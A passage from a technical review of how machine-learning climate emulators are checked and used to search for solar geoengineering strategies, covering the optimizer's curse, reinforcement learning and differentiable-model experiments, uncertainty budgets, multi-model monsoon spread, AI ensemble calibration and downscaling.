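- With sunlight dimmed to cancel the warming, it changes by 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 mm a day.

Dimming removes 0.27 mm a day, or 123% of the increase, which is within the range Lee and colleagues report for sulphur injection. The 0.05 mm figure is a rough guide, partly because this calculation leaves out the heat that sulphate absorbs.

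To test whether an emulator in effect predicts rainfall from temperature, a user can hold the sea at its original temperature, double carbon dioxide, dim the sunlight and see whether rainfall decreases. An emulator with this flaw would show no change. The run can be short, because in eight physics-based models rainfall responded to a quadrupling of carbon dioxide within about ten days, while the sea surface warmed by only 0.1 °C in the first month. Weather varies a lot from day to day, so the user needs to average runs from many starting dates. The study above averaged 96 one-month runs.

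That study's modified ACE got the global response right, which gives some reason for optimism. Its designers looked at two years of results with quadrupled carbon dioxide when choosing the architecture, but they never used the results for half, double or eight times the carbon dioxide, so tuning can't explain its success in those cases. Its regional pattern was less accurate, with rainfall over South America, Africa, India and China increasing less than in the parent model. An emulator that gets global rainfall right can therefore still be wrong about a particular country.

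### The checks in order

It makes sense to run the checks that need only an existing simulation before those that need new runs. If an early check fails, later results mean little until the failure is explained. Checks 5 and 6 compare the emulator with its parent model or a reanalysis, but only in today's climate. None of the nine checks needs a parent run of the intervention.

| | Check | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
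|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Water budget before correction, and the size of each correction | Rainfall that evaporation and humidity don't support | Errors in several terms that happen to balance |
| 2 | Energy budget before correction | Air that warms or cools without a source of heat | Heat in the wrong place; an imbalance copied from the parent |
| 3 | Land evaporation against rainfall over many years | Land that evaporates water it never received | Errors in timing, including lost soil memory |
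| 4 | Sudden jumps, and natural cycles that match the actual dates | Instability and memorised weather | Trends learned from the wrong input |
| 5 | Link between evaporation and rain two to four weeks earlier | Missing soil moisture | How the land would respond to a new climate |
| 6 | Wave forcing in the stratosphere | Wrong links between wind and temperature | The response to aerosol heating |
| 7 | One input held fixed while the others change | A trend attributed to the wrong input | Any influence that has no input |
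| 8 | A small, uniform heating of the lower atmosphere, with cooling above | A global rainfall response of the wrong sign or size | Errors in the split between land and sea |
| 9 | Doubled carbon dioxide with dimmed sunlight and an unchanged sea, where global rainfall should fall because the air still loses heat less easily | Rainfall predicted from temperature alone | Regional rainfall, heating by sulphate and changes in the ocean |

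## Using an emulator to search for the best intervention

A fast emulator makes it possible to try thousands of injection schemes and keep the one with the best score. The emulator has to be more reliable for this search than for predicting the effect of a single scheme chosen in advance. A scheme can score best because it would work well or because the emulator overestimates how well it would work, and the score alone can't show which.

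### Picking the best of several noisy estimates

Suppose an emulator estimates how much regional temperature error each of five schemes would leave, where lower is better. The numbers are invented, and the emulator's errors average zero.

| Scheme | Parent model | Emulator's error | Emulator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 K | +0.08 K | 0.48 K |
| B | 0.45 K | −0.03 K | 0.42 K |
| C | 0.50 K | −0.15 K | 0.35 K |
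| D | 0.50 K | +0.06 K | 0.56 K |
| E | 0.55 K | +0.04 K | 0.59 K |

The search picks scheme C, which the emulator predicts will leave 0.35 K. The parent model would give 0.50 K for C, and scheme A would have been better. The search picks C because the emulator's largest optimistic error happened to be for that scheme.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens on average even when every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V be an option's estimated score and v its true score, with higher scores better. Call the option that the search chooses c and the truly best option b. V_c is at least V_b because the search chose c, and v_c is at most v_b because b is the best. Therefore

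V_c − v_c ≥ V_b − v_b

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimate for b is unbiased. The left-hand side is how much the search overrates its choice, so that amount can't average below zero.

The effect grows with the number of options. If the options are all equally good and the emulator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winner's score is too high on average by 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.54 with ten and about 3.2 with 1,000. With an error standard deviation of 0.1 K, the apparent best of 1,000 equally good schemes would look about 0.32 K better than it is.

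The effect is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. According to Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), which replaces some faulty figures in their paper, three options spaced one standard deviation apart give an average overestimate of 0.54, and the search finds the best one 73% of the time. With a spacing of three standard deviations, the overestimate is 0.07 and the search finds the best one 98% of the time. An emulator can therefore be good enough to reject bad schemes but not to choose between the best few. Errors that all schemes share do less harm, since an emulator that is 0.2 K too warm for every scheme still ranks them correctly.

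Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If the true scores vary between schemes with standard deviation s, and the emulator's errors have standard deviation e, a scheme's apparent advantage over the average should be multiplied by s²/(s² + e²). For s = 0.05 K and e = 0.10 K, the factor is 0.2, so a scheme that looks 0.15 K better than average is probably only about 0.03 K better. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities needed for this correction would come from. For an emulator, running the parent model on a random sample of schemes would give rough values of both s and e.

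This arithmetic assumes that errors are equally large everywhere, but an emulator's errors usually grow with distance from its training data. Kim, Gu and Yuan (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe how optimisers exploit a learned model's inaccuracies in unfamiliar regions and return solutions with misleadingly high predicted scores. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) adds that the training data may be thinnest where the best solutions lie. Suppose an emulator trained on small injections does not capture that each extra tonne cools less than the last. A search for strong cooling would then select large injections, where that error is greatest.

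### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored higher. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2019) proposed applying it to a neural emulator of HadCM3, an older British climate model. The algorithm would control the aerosol in 73 latitude bands, and the strategies it found would then be checked in HadCM3 itself. The paper reports no learned strategy. *Utilizing AI emulators to Model Stratospheric Aerosol Injections* (Agrawal and Schroder de Witt, 2023), a conference abstract, described a version that alternates between updating the emulator and improving the strategy. This design is sensible if each update adds HadCM3 runs near the current strategy, because that is where the emulator most needs to be right. The abstract announces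 a public dataset but gives no results.

The first detailed results came from a study that used no emulator. Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025), in *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, let a reinforcement learning algorithm control the aerosol in a coarse physics-based climate model with a slab ocean. They doubled carbon dioxide abruptly, and every month a neural network used the state of the climate to set the aerosol concentration at seven latitudes. The reward penalised departures from the present-day pattern of temperature and of rainfall minus evaporation. After 34 attempts of 30 simulated years each, the total reward had risen from about −400 to −99, compared with −124 for the best strategy that kept the aerosol the same everywhere and at all times.

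When injection began only after the planet had warmed, the algorithm learned to start with about 50% more aerosol than it needed later, because the ocean is slow to cool. Other researchers had found the same by different methods, which makes the result more believable.

A reward for staying close to the target climate also rewards an algorithm for suppressing natural variability. Quan and colleagues wanted to avoid this, so they scored five-year averages instead of single months. When injection began immediately, the learned strategy still scored slightly better than an undisturbed climate would have, which means it had damped some natural variability.

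The study shows that the method can work, but not that it outperforms existing ones. Quan and colleagues compared it with a constant, uniform aerosol layer, which is easy to improve on, and not with the controllers that most injection studies use. The algorithm also set the aerosol concentration directly, at a height of about 40 km, whereas a real programme could choose only where and how much to inject.

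They estimate that training in a full Earth system model would take about 3,000 simulated years, or two months on 2,000 processors. That may be optimistic, since CM4 would need about six months on 6,399 cores. Either way, the amount of computing needed explains the interest in emulators and in methods that need fewer runs.

### Five bands of cooler sea

Reinforcement learning finds out by trial which changes help. But if a computer can calculate a model's derivatives, one backward pass through a simulation shows how a small change in each control would alter the score. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay, 2026) uses this method to design a cooling pattern. Its main model, JAX-GCM, is coded to allow such derivatives, but it is a simple physics-based atmosphere model rather than an emulator. It has eight levels and cells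 roughly 400 km across.

They warmed every sea surface by 4 K and then let an optimiser cool the sea in five bands, centred on 45°N, 20°N, the equator, 20°S and 45°S. The cooling in each band is strongest at the centre and fades smoothly to the north and south. The optimiser chose the five amplitudes, a₁ to a₅, afresh every eight days, aiming to bring air temperature over land back to its value in the unwarmed model. It minimised

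L = α⟨d⟩² + β⟨(d − ⟨d⟩)²⟩ + μ · mean(a²) + λ · mean((a − a′)²)

Here d is the difference from the unwarmed temperature at each place on land, averaged over the eight days, and ⟨ ⟩ means the average over all land. The first term penalises an error in the land average, and the second penalises errors that vary from place to place. The last two terms penalise large amplitudes and sudden changes from the previous amplitudes, a′.

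Dubey and colleagues compared two objectives. Both set α = 1, but the land-mean objective sets β = 0, so it ignores the pattern, while the pattern objective sets β = 0.5. If half the land is 1 K too warm and the other half 1 K too cold, the temperature terms add up to 0 under the land-mean objective and 0.5 under the pattern objective.

For each eight-day segment, the optimiser ran the model, calculated the derivatives, adjusted the amplitudes and repeated this 15 times. It then applied the result and moved on to the next eight days. The segments have to be short because the atmosphere is chaotic. After a week or two, a tiny change in sea temperature produces completely different weather, and the derivatives mostly reflect that weather rather than the climate.

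To find out how long a segment could be, Dubey and colleagues also estimated the derivatives directly. They raised and lowered one band's amplitude by 1 K, reran the segment both times and calculated

slope = [L(a + 1 K) − L(a − 1 K)] / 2 K

This is called a finite difference. They compared the finite difference with the backward pass for each band, at four times of year, from two starting amplitudes and under both objectives. The correlation was 0.91 for 7-day segments and 0.87 for 14-day segments, but only 0.49 for 28-day segments, where the derivatives sometimes had the wrong sign.

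Poor derivatives didn't always spoil the result. A run with 30-day segments removed 95% of the average land warming, even though noise exceeded signal in 20 of its 24 segments. A run with 50-day segments removed only 46%. A good final score is therefore weak evidence that the derivatives were right, so the finite-difference test was worth doing separately.

With eight-day segments and the pattern objective, the strategy removed 92.3% of the average land warming. It took about ten weeks to approach the target and held it for the rest of the two-year run. But the 92.3% figure is weak evidence for the value of optimising, because in a one-year comparison, setting all five bands to −4 K brought the land average within 0.05 K of the target, while the learned strategy missed it by 0.25 K.

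Dubey and colleagues found that the learned strategy left smaller regional errors than a flat strategy, which used the same amplitude in every band and prescribed the same average cooling as the learned one. The table shows the typical regional error that remained over land, converted from their scores into a share of the error with no intervention.

| Variable | Learned strategy | Flat strategy, equal effort |
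|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 19% | 22% |
| Rainfall | 32% | 38% |
| Evaporation | 14% | 21% |
| Humidity | 12% | 17% |

The learned strategy performs best on all four, but by modest margins. Holding each band at its average amplitude worked just as well as adjusting it every eight days, even though the learned amplitude at 45°N varied by 2.7 K over the year. The objective is almost flat near its minimum, so an optimiser can produce a clear seasonal pattern that doesn't measurably change the score.

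### The right average with the wrong rainfall

The land-mean objective removed 93.2% of the average land warming, slightly more than the pattern objective. But it concentrated the cooling at the equator, where it turned the warmed climate's excess rain into a deficit of about the same size. Under the pattern objective, the remaining rainfall error at the equator was almost ten times smaller, although neither objective included rainfall.

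The published amplitudes help to explain this. Neighbouring bands overlap, so the sea at the centre of a band cools by more than that band's own amplitude. Adding the overlaps gives the total cooling:

| Centre of band | Pattern objective | Land-mean objective | −4 K in every band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45°N | 5.6 K | 3.8 K | 4.2 K |
| 20°N | 4.2 K | 4.3 K | 4.7 K |
| Equator | 4.1 K | 5.2 K | 5.1 K |
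| 20°S | 3.9 K | 3.3 K | 4.7 K |
| 45°S | 3.9 K | 1.7 K | 4.2 K |

The land-mean strategy left the equatorial sea 1.2 K colder than before the warming, which suppressed storms in the tropical rain belt. It also left the sea at 45°S 2.3 K too warm, and the two errors offset each other in the land average. The pattern strategy brought the sea within about 0.2 K of its original temperature at four of the five centres. Setting every band to −4 K doesn't cool the sea uniformly either, and correcting for the overlap probably accounts for much of the learned strategy's advantage.

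Dubey and colleagues conclude that matching the pattern of land temperature may be enough to restore rainfall. Their set-up makes this much easier than it would be in reality. The only change to the climate was a warmer sea, so cooling the sea by 4 K everywhere would restore the original climate, including its rainfall. With real greenhouse warming, the extra carbon dioxide would still reduce rainfall even after temperatures were restored.

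Work on injection itself suggests the opposite. In *Using optimization tools to explore stratospheric aerosol injection strategies*, Brody, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for the best mix of seven injection latitudes in CESM2. They too scored the whole temperature pattern, and they found that the best strategies for temperature were not the best for rainfall. Dubey and colleagues cite a study of controlled injection in which rainfall recovered only when it was an explicit target. The safer lesson from Dubey and colleagues' own experiment is that a good score on the target can hide damage elsewhere.

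### Replaying the strategy in two emulators

Dubey and colleagues then applied the JAX-GCM strategy, unchanged, in LUCIE and NeuralGCM. The replay lasted only one year because NeuralGCM becomes unstable after about that long. The table again gives the typical error that remained over land and, in brackets, the result for −4 K in every band.

| Model | Temperature | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| JAX-GCM | 20% (24%) | 37% (44%) |
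| NeuralGCM | 21% (31%) | 71% (95%) |
| LUCIE | 66% (112%) | 75% (100%) |

The strategy beat the simple alternative in every case. If its advantage had depended on a quirk of JAX-GCM, it should have disappeared in the other models. But any model that responds sensibly to sea temperature should recover when something cancels most of the sea's warming, so this was a fairly easy test. JAX-GCM and NeuralGCM also use the same kind of solver for the large-scale movement of air, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

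LUCIE is the more independent of the two, and it recovered least. When the sea warmed by 4 K, its land had warmed by only 1.8 K, compared with 3.8 K in JAX-GCM, so its land response to the sea was already too weak. With every band set to −4 K, its temperature pattern was worse than with no intervention.

When Dubey and colleagues optimised the bands separately in each model with the pattern objective, the strategy found with NeuralGCM also cooled 45°N most. The strategy found with LUCIE cooled 45°N least, by 2.7 K, and cooled 20°N and 20°S most. In LUCIE, that strategy removed 82% of the average land warming, so someone using only LUCIE would have thought the search successful and had no sign that other models led to a different pattern. Dubey and colleagues suspect the cause is LUCIE's poor handling of unfamiliar sea temperatures, which seems likely.

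They don't report replaying LUCIE's strategy in JAX-GCM. That test would come closer to showing whether a strategy found in an emulator works in a physics-based model, which is what emulator users need to know.

The experiment contains no aerosols, no change in radiation and no ocean that responds, and Dubey and colleagues present it as a demonstration of an algorithm, not a plan. Extending it to real injection looks like a large step because the responses are much slower. Air over land responds to a cooler sea within days, so eight-day segments were long enough to show the effect of each adjustment. A sulphate layer takes months to build up and the ocean takes years to respond, far longer than the 14 days over which the derivatives were reliable.

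### Checking the winner

It makes sense to first check the variables that were not in the objective, because the simulation already contains them. These include rainfall, evaporation, seasonal extremes and the size of natural variability. If one of them looks bad, it can be added to the objective, but it then stops being an independent check, so some variables should stay out of the objective permanently.

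The next step is to compare the winning strategy with simple strategies that use equal effort, which for sulphur means the same number of tonnes a year. The winner's advantage also has to be larger than the emulator's error, and Brody and colleagues show how to test this. They used their emulator, which adds together fixed response patterns for different injection strategies, to predict the results of a strategy that CESM2 had already simulated. The emulator's score for that strategy fell about halfway between the strategy's score in CESM2 and the score of the supposed best strategy for temperature. Emulator error could therefore account for much of the apparent improvement.

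Natural variability was about as large. When Brody and colleagues repeated the search on each of three CESM2 simulations separately, the best strategy changed. Removing the equator from the allowed latitudes also made no detectable difference to the climate, although the best strategies had relied on it heavily. This change cut sulphur dioxide use by about 3 million tonnes a year. Brody and colleagues still expect that some strategy could detectably improve rainfall without making temperature worse, but only with about 1 °C of cooling or more.

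A strategy that passes these comparisons can then be tested in other models without further adjustment. Weather forecasting gives an idea of how much of the gain may be lost in another model. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts to reduce the errors of GraphCast, an AI weather model. The adjustments reduced GraphCast's error four days ahead by 62% on average. The same starting conditions reduced the error of Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design, by only 21%. Some of the gain was therefore specific to GraphCast, though Pangu-Weather's own biases probably explain part of the difference.

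*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) uses the second model during the search. Pangu-Weather tests each proposed change to the starting conditions with a ten-day forecast, and the search keeps only the changes that this forecast supports. This could also work for injection strategies, but the second model would no longer be independent, so the final replay would need a third model. The models should also come from different parent models, so that they don't share the same errors.

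The last check, which takes the most computing, is to run the winning strategy in a full Earth system model. Farley and colleagues did this in CESM2 for the three-actor scenario they had designed with CIDER. Brody and colleagues didn't rerun their best strategies, and nobody has yet tested the five-band strategy in a model whose ocean can respond. A rerun is especially useful because the full model's errors didn't affect which strategy was chosen. If a group reruns several finalists and picks the best, some of the optimizer's curse returns, so each finalist needs several simulations. A disappointing result can still serve as training data for another round of searching.

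Even a successful rerun only shows that the strategy works in that one parent model. *Comparison of UKESM1 and CESM2 simulations* (Henry, Haywood and colleagues, 2023) used the same temperature targets and the same kind of controller in both models. CESM2 met the targets, but considerable Arctic warming remained in UKESM1. *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM* (Brody, MacMartin and colleagues, 2026) then searched for the best strategy in each model and found that the best strategies for CESM2 inject mainly at low latitudes, while those for UKESM1 inject mainly at high latitudes.

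They trace most of that difference to the pattern of greenhouse warming in each model, not to how the models respond to injection. An emulator could therefore reproduce the effects of sulphur perfectly and still lead to the wrong strategy, because the model it was trained on puts greenhouse warming in the wrong places. Injecting at 15°N, 15°S, 60°N and 60°S worked reasonably well in both models. Until we know which model is closer to the real Earth, that compromise looks better than either model's optimum.

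## Carrying uncertainty through to local impacts

Someone planning a reservoir or a harvest needs to know what an intervention would do to one river basin, and how far off that estimate could be. At least four things make an emulated estimate uncertain:

- Emulator error, which is the gap between the emulator and its parent model.
- Disagreement among parent models, which gives a rough idea of how far any one of them could be from the Earth.
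- Internal variability, because even a perfect model couldn't predict which wet and dry years will occur.
- The choice of scenario, including future emissions and when, where and for how long somebody injects.

Scenarios mostly represent decisions, so it makes sense to give a separate estimate for each one. An average over a world with injection and a world without it would not describe either world.

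Volcanic eruptions, whose timing nobody controls, add to the uncertainty. *Future volcanic eruptions shift the timing of net-zero emissions* (Rehfeld, 2026) used a fast regional simulator to add 300 possible sequences of eruptions to SSP5-3.4, the scenario in which carbon dioxide peaks and then falls. The eruptions increased the uncertainty in global temperature by 0.32 °C, or 89%, compared with internal variability alone. For half the world's population, uncertainty in yearly regional temperature rose by 50% or more. A projection of 35 years of injection that assumes no large eruptions will therefore give too narrow a range.

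### Adding the parts together

If the other three parts are independent of one another, their variances add:

σ² = σ²(emulator) + σ²(parents) + σ²(internal)

Each σ is a standard deviation, the typical size of that error. Because the formula adds squares, the largest error has a disproportionate effect on the total. For example, errors of 3 and 1 combine to about 3.2, so removing the smaller one only lowers the total to 3.

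When three regions of cloud were brightened at once, AiBEDO, the emulator for marine cloud brightening, produced a rainfall map that had a pattern correlation of 0.72 with the map from its parent model, CESM2. That correlation leaves at least 1 − 0.72² ≈ 0.48 of the variance in CESM2's map unexplained, so AiBEDO's typical regional error was at least √0.48 ≈ 0.69 times the typical regional change in rainfall.

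Suppose an emulator of this quality predicts that a basin will lose 0.30 mm of rain a day, averaged over 20 years, and suppose this change is typical for the map. The other numbers in the table are invented.

| Part | Calculation | Standard deviation (mm a day) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator error | 0.69 × 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.043 |
| Disagreement among parents | Assumed | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Internal variability of a 20-year average | 0.45 / √20 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
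| Total | √0.093 | 0.30 | 0.093 |

The estimate is a loss of 0.30 ± 0.30 mm a day. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about an 84% chance that the basin gets drier. Halving the emulator's error would reduce the total uncertainty to 0.25 mm a day, and a perfect emulator would still leave 0.22 mm.

A useful report of this result would give the scenario, the years, the parent model, and all three parts of the uncertainty as well as the total. A reader who sees only "±0.30" can't tell whether a better emulator would reduce the uncertainty or whether the result depends mostly on the choice of parent model.

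The range can widen sharply when the rainfall goes into an impact model. If the basin receives 3.0 mm of rain a day and loses 2.4 mm to evaporation, 0.6 mm runs off into the river. With evaporation unchanged, losing 0.30 mm of rain halves the runoff, and within one standard deviation of that loss, runoff ranges from zero to the original 0.6 mm. Running the impact model on many possible rainfall maps is therefore safer than running it on the average map alone. Each map should stay whole, because a drought across the entire basin does more harm than dry spells in different parts in different years.

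The formula fails when the parts are linked. If the emulator and its parent tend to exaggerate the same regional changes, with a correlation of ρ between their errors, the total variance gains another term:

2ρ · σ(emulator) · σ(parents)

With ρ = 0.5, the total in the example rises from 0.30 to 0.37 mm. A negative correlation would lower it.

The formula can also count internal variability twice. Testers measure an emulator's error against a small number of parent runs, so the measured error includes chance variation in those runs. CIDER's typical error in global temperature, for instance, was about the size of the chance variation in a three-run average. The tester should subtract that variation from the emulator's error, then add the future climate's variability once.

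A larger risk is using an emulator error measured under the wrong conditions. The pyramid flow's error was about 30% larger in the held-out UKESM1 injection run than in an ordinary scenario, so an error bar taken from ordinary scenarios would have been too small for that run.

### Six monsoons in four models

A user with a single emulator can't see how much the parent climate models differ. *Uncertainty in Regional Monsoon Responses to Solar Radiation Modification* (Hirasawa, 2026) measured these differences for monsoons and compared them with the effect of choosing a different intervention.

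The study used four Earth system models: CESM2, UKESM1, E3SMv3 and MIROC-ES2H. Each simulated a middle-of-the-road emissions scenario and three interventions: aerosol injection at mid-latitudes, seasonal injection at high latitudes, and cloud brightening over mid-latitude oceans. The target for all three was the 2020–2039 average global temperature, nominally 1.5 °C above pre-industrial. For six monsoon regions, the study compared when the rains start, peak and end, how long they last, how much rain falls in the season, how many days are wet and how hard it rains on those days.

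Without intervention, most of the monsoons brought more rain and ended later by the late century. Both kinds of injection reduced the increase in rain, but cloud brightening left more of the increase in place in several regions. Changes in season length usually explained more of the change in total rain than any other factor.

For most combinations of region and monsoon feature, the four models differed more from one another than the three interventions did. The exception was South Asia, where the choice of intervention mattered more than the choice of model for most features.

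For most of these regions, then, an emulator trained on one parent model leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of parent. That uncertainty is larger than the differences in rainfall between interventions that the emulator is being used to study.

Parent models that disagree about the effect of each intervention can still agree on how the interventions compare. Suppose parent A gives rainfall changes of +0.3 and +0.1 mm a day for two interventions, and parent B gives −0.2 and −0.4. The parents disagree by 0.5 mm a day about each intervention, but both find the second one drier by 0.2 mm a day. If B instead gave −0.4 and −0.2, the parents would disagree about which is drier, and an emulator of A would show high confidence in a ranking that B reverses. Users therefore need to know how much the *difference* between interventions varies across parents. Hirasawa warns that a single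 model can exaggerate or hide the differences between interventions.

South Asia looks like a better place to use an emulator for comparing interventions, provided the emulator can represent a monsoon. CIDER has no seasonal cycle, and the pyramid flow's maps are monthly at best, so neither can show when the rains start. The closer agreement between four models there doesn't prove that they are right.

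Four models are a small sample. If their results follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 3.7 times the measured one. With two models, the upper limit is about 32 times. CIDER's two parent models can show that a result depends on the parent, but they are too few to give a reliable error bar.

Geoengineering can also reduce the disagreement between models. *On solar geoengineering and climate uncertainty* compared 12 models and found that they agreed more closely about regional temperature and rainfall with both extra carbon dioxide and dimmed sunlight than with extra carbon dioxide alone. A simple calculation suggests why. If greenhouse gases add 2 watts per square metre, a model that warms by 0.6 K for each of those watts predicts 1.2 K of warming, and one that warms by 1.0 K predicts 2.0 K. If dimming removes the same 2 watts, both predict roughly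 zero, so most of the disagreement caused by their different sensitivities disappears.

But dimming the sun in a model leaves out the aerosol. If the models simulated injection itself, they would also differ in how much sunlight each tonne blocks and where the particles go. In *Identifying the sources of uncertainty in climate model simulations*, Visioni and colleagues compared models that simulated both sulphur injection and a dimmed sun. In all the models, injection could reduce surface warming both globally and locally, but the results differed enough that the paper advises caution in using them to assess specific impacts.

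### How to read the spread of an AI ensemble

Fast emulators make it easy to produce hundreds of runs, which together look like a full account of the uncertainty. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* tested whether they are by comparing the AIMIP models with five physics-based models that also ran with prescribed sea temperatures. It separates the spread among runs of one model (internal variability) from the spread among the averages of different models.

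The table gives monthly variances over 1979 to 2014, along with a test in which the sea was 2 K warmer. Moisture means the water vapour between roughly 1.5 and 5.5 km up.

| Variance | Physics-based models | AI models | AI models, sea 2 K warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land temperature, among runs (K²) | 2.84 | 2.37 | 2.60 |
| Land temperature, among models (K²) | 2.18 | 0.73 | 1.42 |
| Moisture, among runs (mm²) | 2.01 | 1.96 | 2.82 |
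| Moisture, among models (mm²) | 1.40 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

These AI figures leave out cBottle and MD-1.5, which generate their maps from random noise. Those two had far too little internal variability, averaging 0.91 K² for land temperature.

The variance among models also includes some chance variation, because averaging five runs still leaves a fifth of the variance of a single run. Subtracting this gives 2.18 − 2.84/5 = 1.61 K² for the physics-based models and 0.73 − 2.37/5 = 0.26 K² for the AI models. The variance among the AI models is then about a sixth of that among the physics-based models, compared with a third before the correction.

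The AI models also produced milder extremes. The threshold for the hottest 1% of months over land was more than 1 K lower than in the physics-based models. Most of the difference came from a weaker response to the seasons and to sea temperature, and only 14% came from weaker internal variability. Running more copies of the same emulators would therefore not correct it.

A smaller spread is not necessarily worse, so the study checked both groups against ERA5. It ranked each ERA5 month among all the simulated months for the same place. The ranks are spread evenly if the simulated range is right, cluster at the extremes if it is too narrow, and cluster in the middle if it is too wide. For temperature, the AI range was slightly too narrow, and the physics-based range was too wide by a larger margin. However, the AI models had trained on those same ERA5 years, and their range was still too narrow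 from 2015 to 2024.

Those later years give the clearest reason not to treat the spread as uncertainty about the real climate. All seven AI models were colder than ERA5, by 0.45 K on average, while the standard deviation among them was only 0.39 K. If their errors had been independent and centred on zero, their average should have been off by about 0.39/√7 ≈ 0.15 K. The models were all trained on the same reanalysis and were all given observed sea temperatures but no carbon dioxide data, so they could easily share an error that wouldn't show up in the spread among them.

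For n models whose errors each have variance σ² and correlate with one another by ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the models' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging more models can shrink the error towards zero. When ρ = 0.5, averaging even a thousand models reduces the typical error by only 29%. The same limit applies to emulators trained on one parent model's injection runs. Their average may match the parent more closely, but it still includes all of the parent's own error.

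Every run in these ensembles also used the same prescribed ocean conditions, with the same El Niño events and warming, so the spread contains no uncertainty about the ocean. A projection of injection would need to include that uncertainty, since CESM2 can reach different ocean states under the same temperature targets.

When the sea was 2 K warmer, the variance among the AI models' land temperatures roughly doubled. This increase is a useful sign that the models were operating outside the conditions they were trained on, but it doesn't measure how uncertain the real response is. Much of it comes from models that responded unphysically, including ACE2.1-ERA5, whose own runs also began to differ from one another. The physics-based models are poorly calibrated too, but they give a better starting point for estimating the uncertainty of an untried intervention because they at least calculate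 how the new forcing would act.

### Parents that miss the observed warming

*The calibration deficit* (Cox, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest physics-based Earth system models are more complex than the previous generation and reproduce aspects of the current climate better, but they generally match the record of global warming less well. It hypothesizes that methods for tuning the models have not kept up with their complexity.

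An emulator that matches its parent model more closely can also reproduce that model's known faults. If the parent model warms too fast, an emulator that copies it perfectly will too, and a search for the right injection rate will start from too much warming.

Part of the difficulty is computing time. A large model can have tens or hundreds of adjustable settings, and each run can take thousands of processor-hours. *Model calibration using ESEm v1.1.0* (Watson-Parris, Williams and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that emulates such a model so that researchers can explore how the settings affect its output. Cox and colleagues favour this approach, in which machine learning tunes the model and the physics-based model projects climates outside the record. This looks safer than using an emulator to predict the effects of an intervention directly, because modellers can run the full model with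 the chosen settings and check whether it improved.

Users who can't retune a model can still weight some models more heavily than others. *Overview of ParallelClim-WestUS-Daily* (2026) describes a dataset that estimates what the weather of the western United States from 1951 to 2025 would have been without human influence on the climate. The dataset averages the changes simulated by 24 climate models, weighted by how well each model matches global temperature trends. The weighting limits the influence of models that are probably too sensitive to greenhouse gases.

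The same weighting could help with the greenhouse part of a geoengineering projection, but it would help much less with the aerosol part. A model with too much greenhouse warming and too much aerosol cooling can still match the observed total temperature change, so it would get as much weight as an accurate model. To tell the two apart, we would need evidence specific to aerosols, such as the climate's response to the Pinatubo eruption.

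### From a grid cell to a valley

Even a well-tuned model gives only one value for each grid cell, which may contain a coast, a mountain range and several valleys. Reflective's *Downscaling simulations* notes that models also have systematic biases, such as too much rain in some regions, and that these need correcting before impact models can give realistic results.

Downscaling turns this coarse output into finer local estimates. Dynamical downscaling runs a detailed physics-based model over one region, with the coarse model supplying conditions at the region's edges. Statistical downscaling, which needs much less computing, learns from past observations how local conditions relate to coarse ones and applies that relationship to the future. This works only if the relationship stays the same, an assumption called stationarity.

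An intervention could change the relationship between a grid cell's average rain and the rain at each place within it. For example, a cell might have a mountain range down the middle, where the usual westerly winds drop 1.6 times the cell's average rain on the western side and 0.4 times on the eastern side. If the average is 5 mm a day, the two sides get 8 and 2 mm. If heating in the stratosphere then shifted the winds so that the factors became 1.2 and 0.8, the true figures would be 6 and 4 mm, but the downscaling method would still give 8 and 2. Its estimate for the eastern side would be half the true value, even though the climate model got the average exactly right.

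Observations can't show how large such errors would be under an intervention. In *Mitigating Non-stationarity in Machine Learning-Based Downscaling of Climate Projections*, Wang, Visioni and colleagues (2026) instead tested each method on simulated temperature and rainfall from the Max Planck Institute's Earth system model. Each method reconstructed finer fields from coarser ones for several emissions scenarios and for solar geoengineering.

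They first trained a U-Net directly on the historical period. As the warming in the test scenario increased, its typical error in global mean temperature rose from 0.43 °C to 1.32 °C, which is more than the cooling in many injection experiments. This failure is surprising because the coarse map already contains the global mean. Interpolating that map to a finer grid would have kept the mean almost unchanged, so the network was discarding correct information.

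The remedy left the network's architecture alone and changed the data. Wang and colleagues had the network predict only a residual, the detail that has to be added to the coarse field. They also removed the linear trend at each grid point and rescaled the remaining variations. In outline, the network's input becomes

z = (x − a − bt) / s

where x is the temperature at a grid point, a + bt is its straight-line trend over time t, and s is the typical size of the variations around that trend. If a place warms from 15 °C to 19 °C, the raw value may lie outside anything in the training data, but a month 0.5 °C above the trend looks familiar.

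With these changes, the error stayed below 0.27 °C in every scenario. The method also beat quantile delta mapping, a common statistical technique, on spatial and temporal measures, and ran five to six times faster. Those spatial results are better evidence of useful local detail than the global mean is.

Solar geoengineering was still harder to downscale than ordinary emissions scenarios, and some commonly used methods did worse on it. One possible reason is that the temperature trend isn't linear, since temperature may rise for decades, level off when injection begins and jump if injection stops. Removing the trend also can't restore a local relationship that has changed, such as the one between wind and rain in the mountain example. Wang and colleagues used their method to produce monthly temperatures on a 0.25° grid (about 28 km at the equator) for G6sulfur, the GeoMIP injection experiment.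 These data don't include the daily rainfall that some planners need.

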